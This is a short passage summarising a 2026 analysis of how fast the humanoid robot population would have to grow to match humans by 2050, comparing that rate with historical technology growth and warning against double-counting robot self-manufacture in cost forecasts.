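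*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the android population would have to grow by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months, to equal the human population by 2050. The calculation doesn't borrow a growth rate from another technology, so readers can compare the required rate with any historical record. Humanoid shipments are now growing faster than that. Among Lafond and colleagues' 51 products, cumulative production grew that fast for only four, all of them information hardware, and only DRAM and transistors sustained that rate for 25 years or more.

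The paper also separates ordinary manufacturing growth from growth in which robots make robots, so that forecasters don't count the same feedback twice. RethinkX's forecast could easily make this mistake. An experience curve fitted to rising robot output already includes any savings from robots that work in robot factories, so subtracting those savings again would make the forecast price fall too fast.
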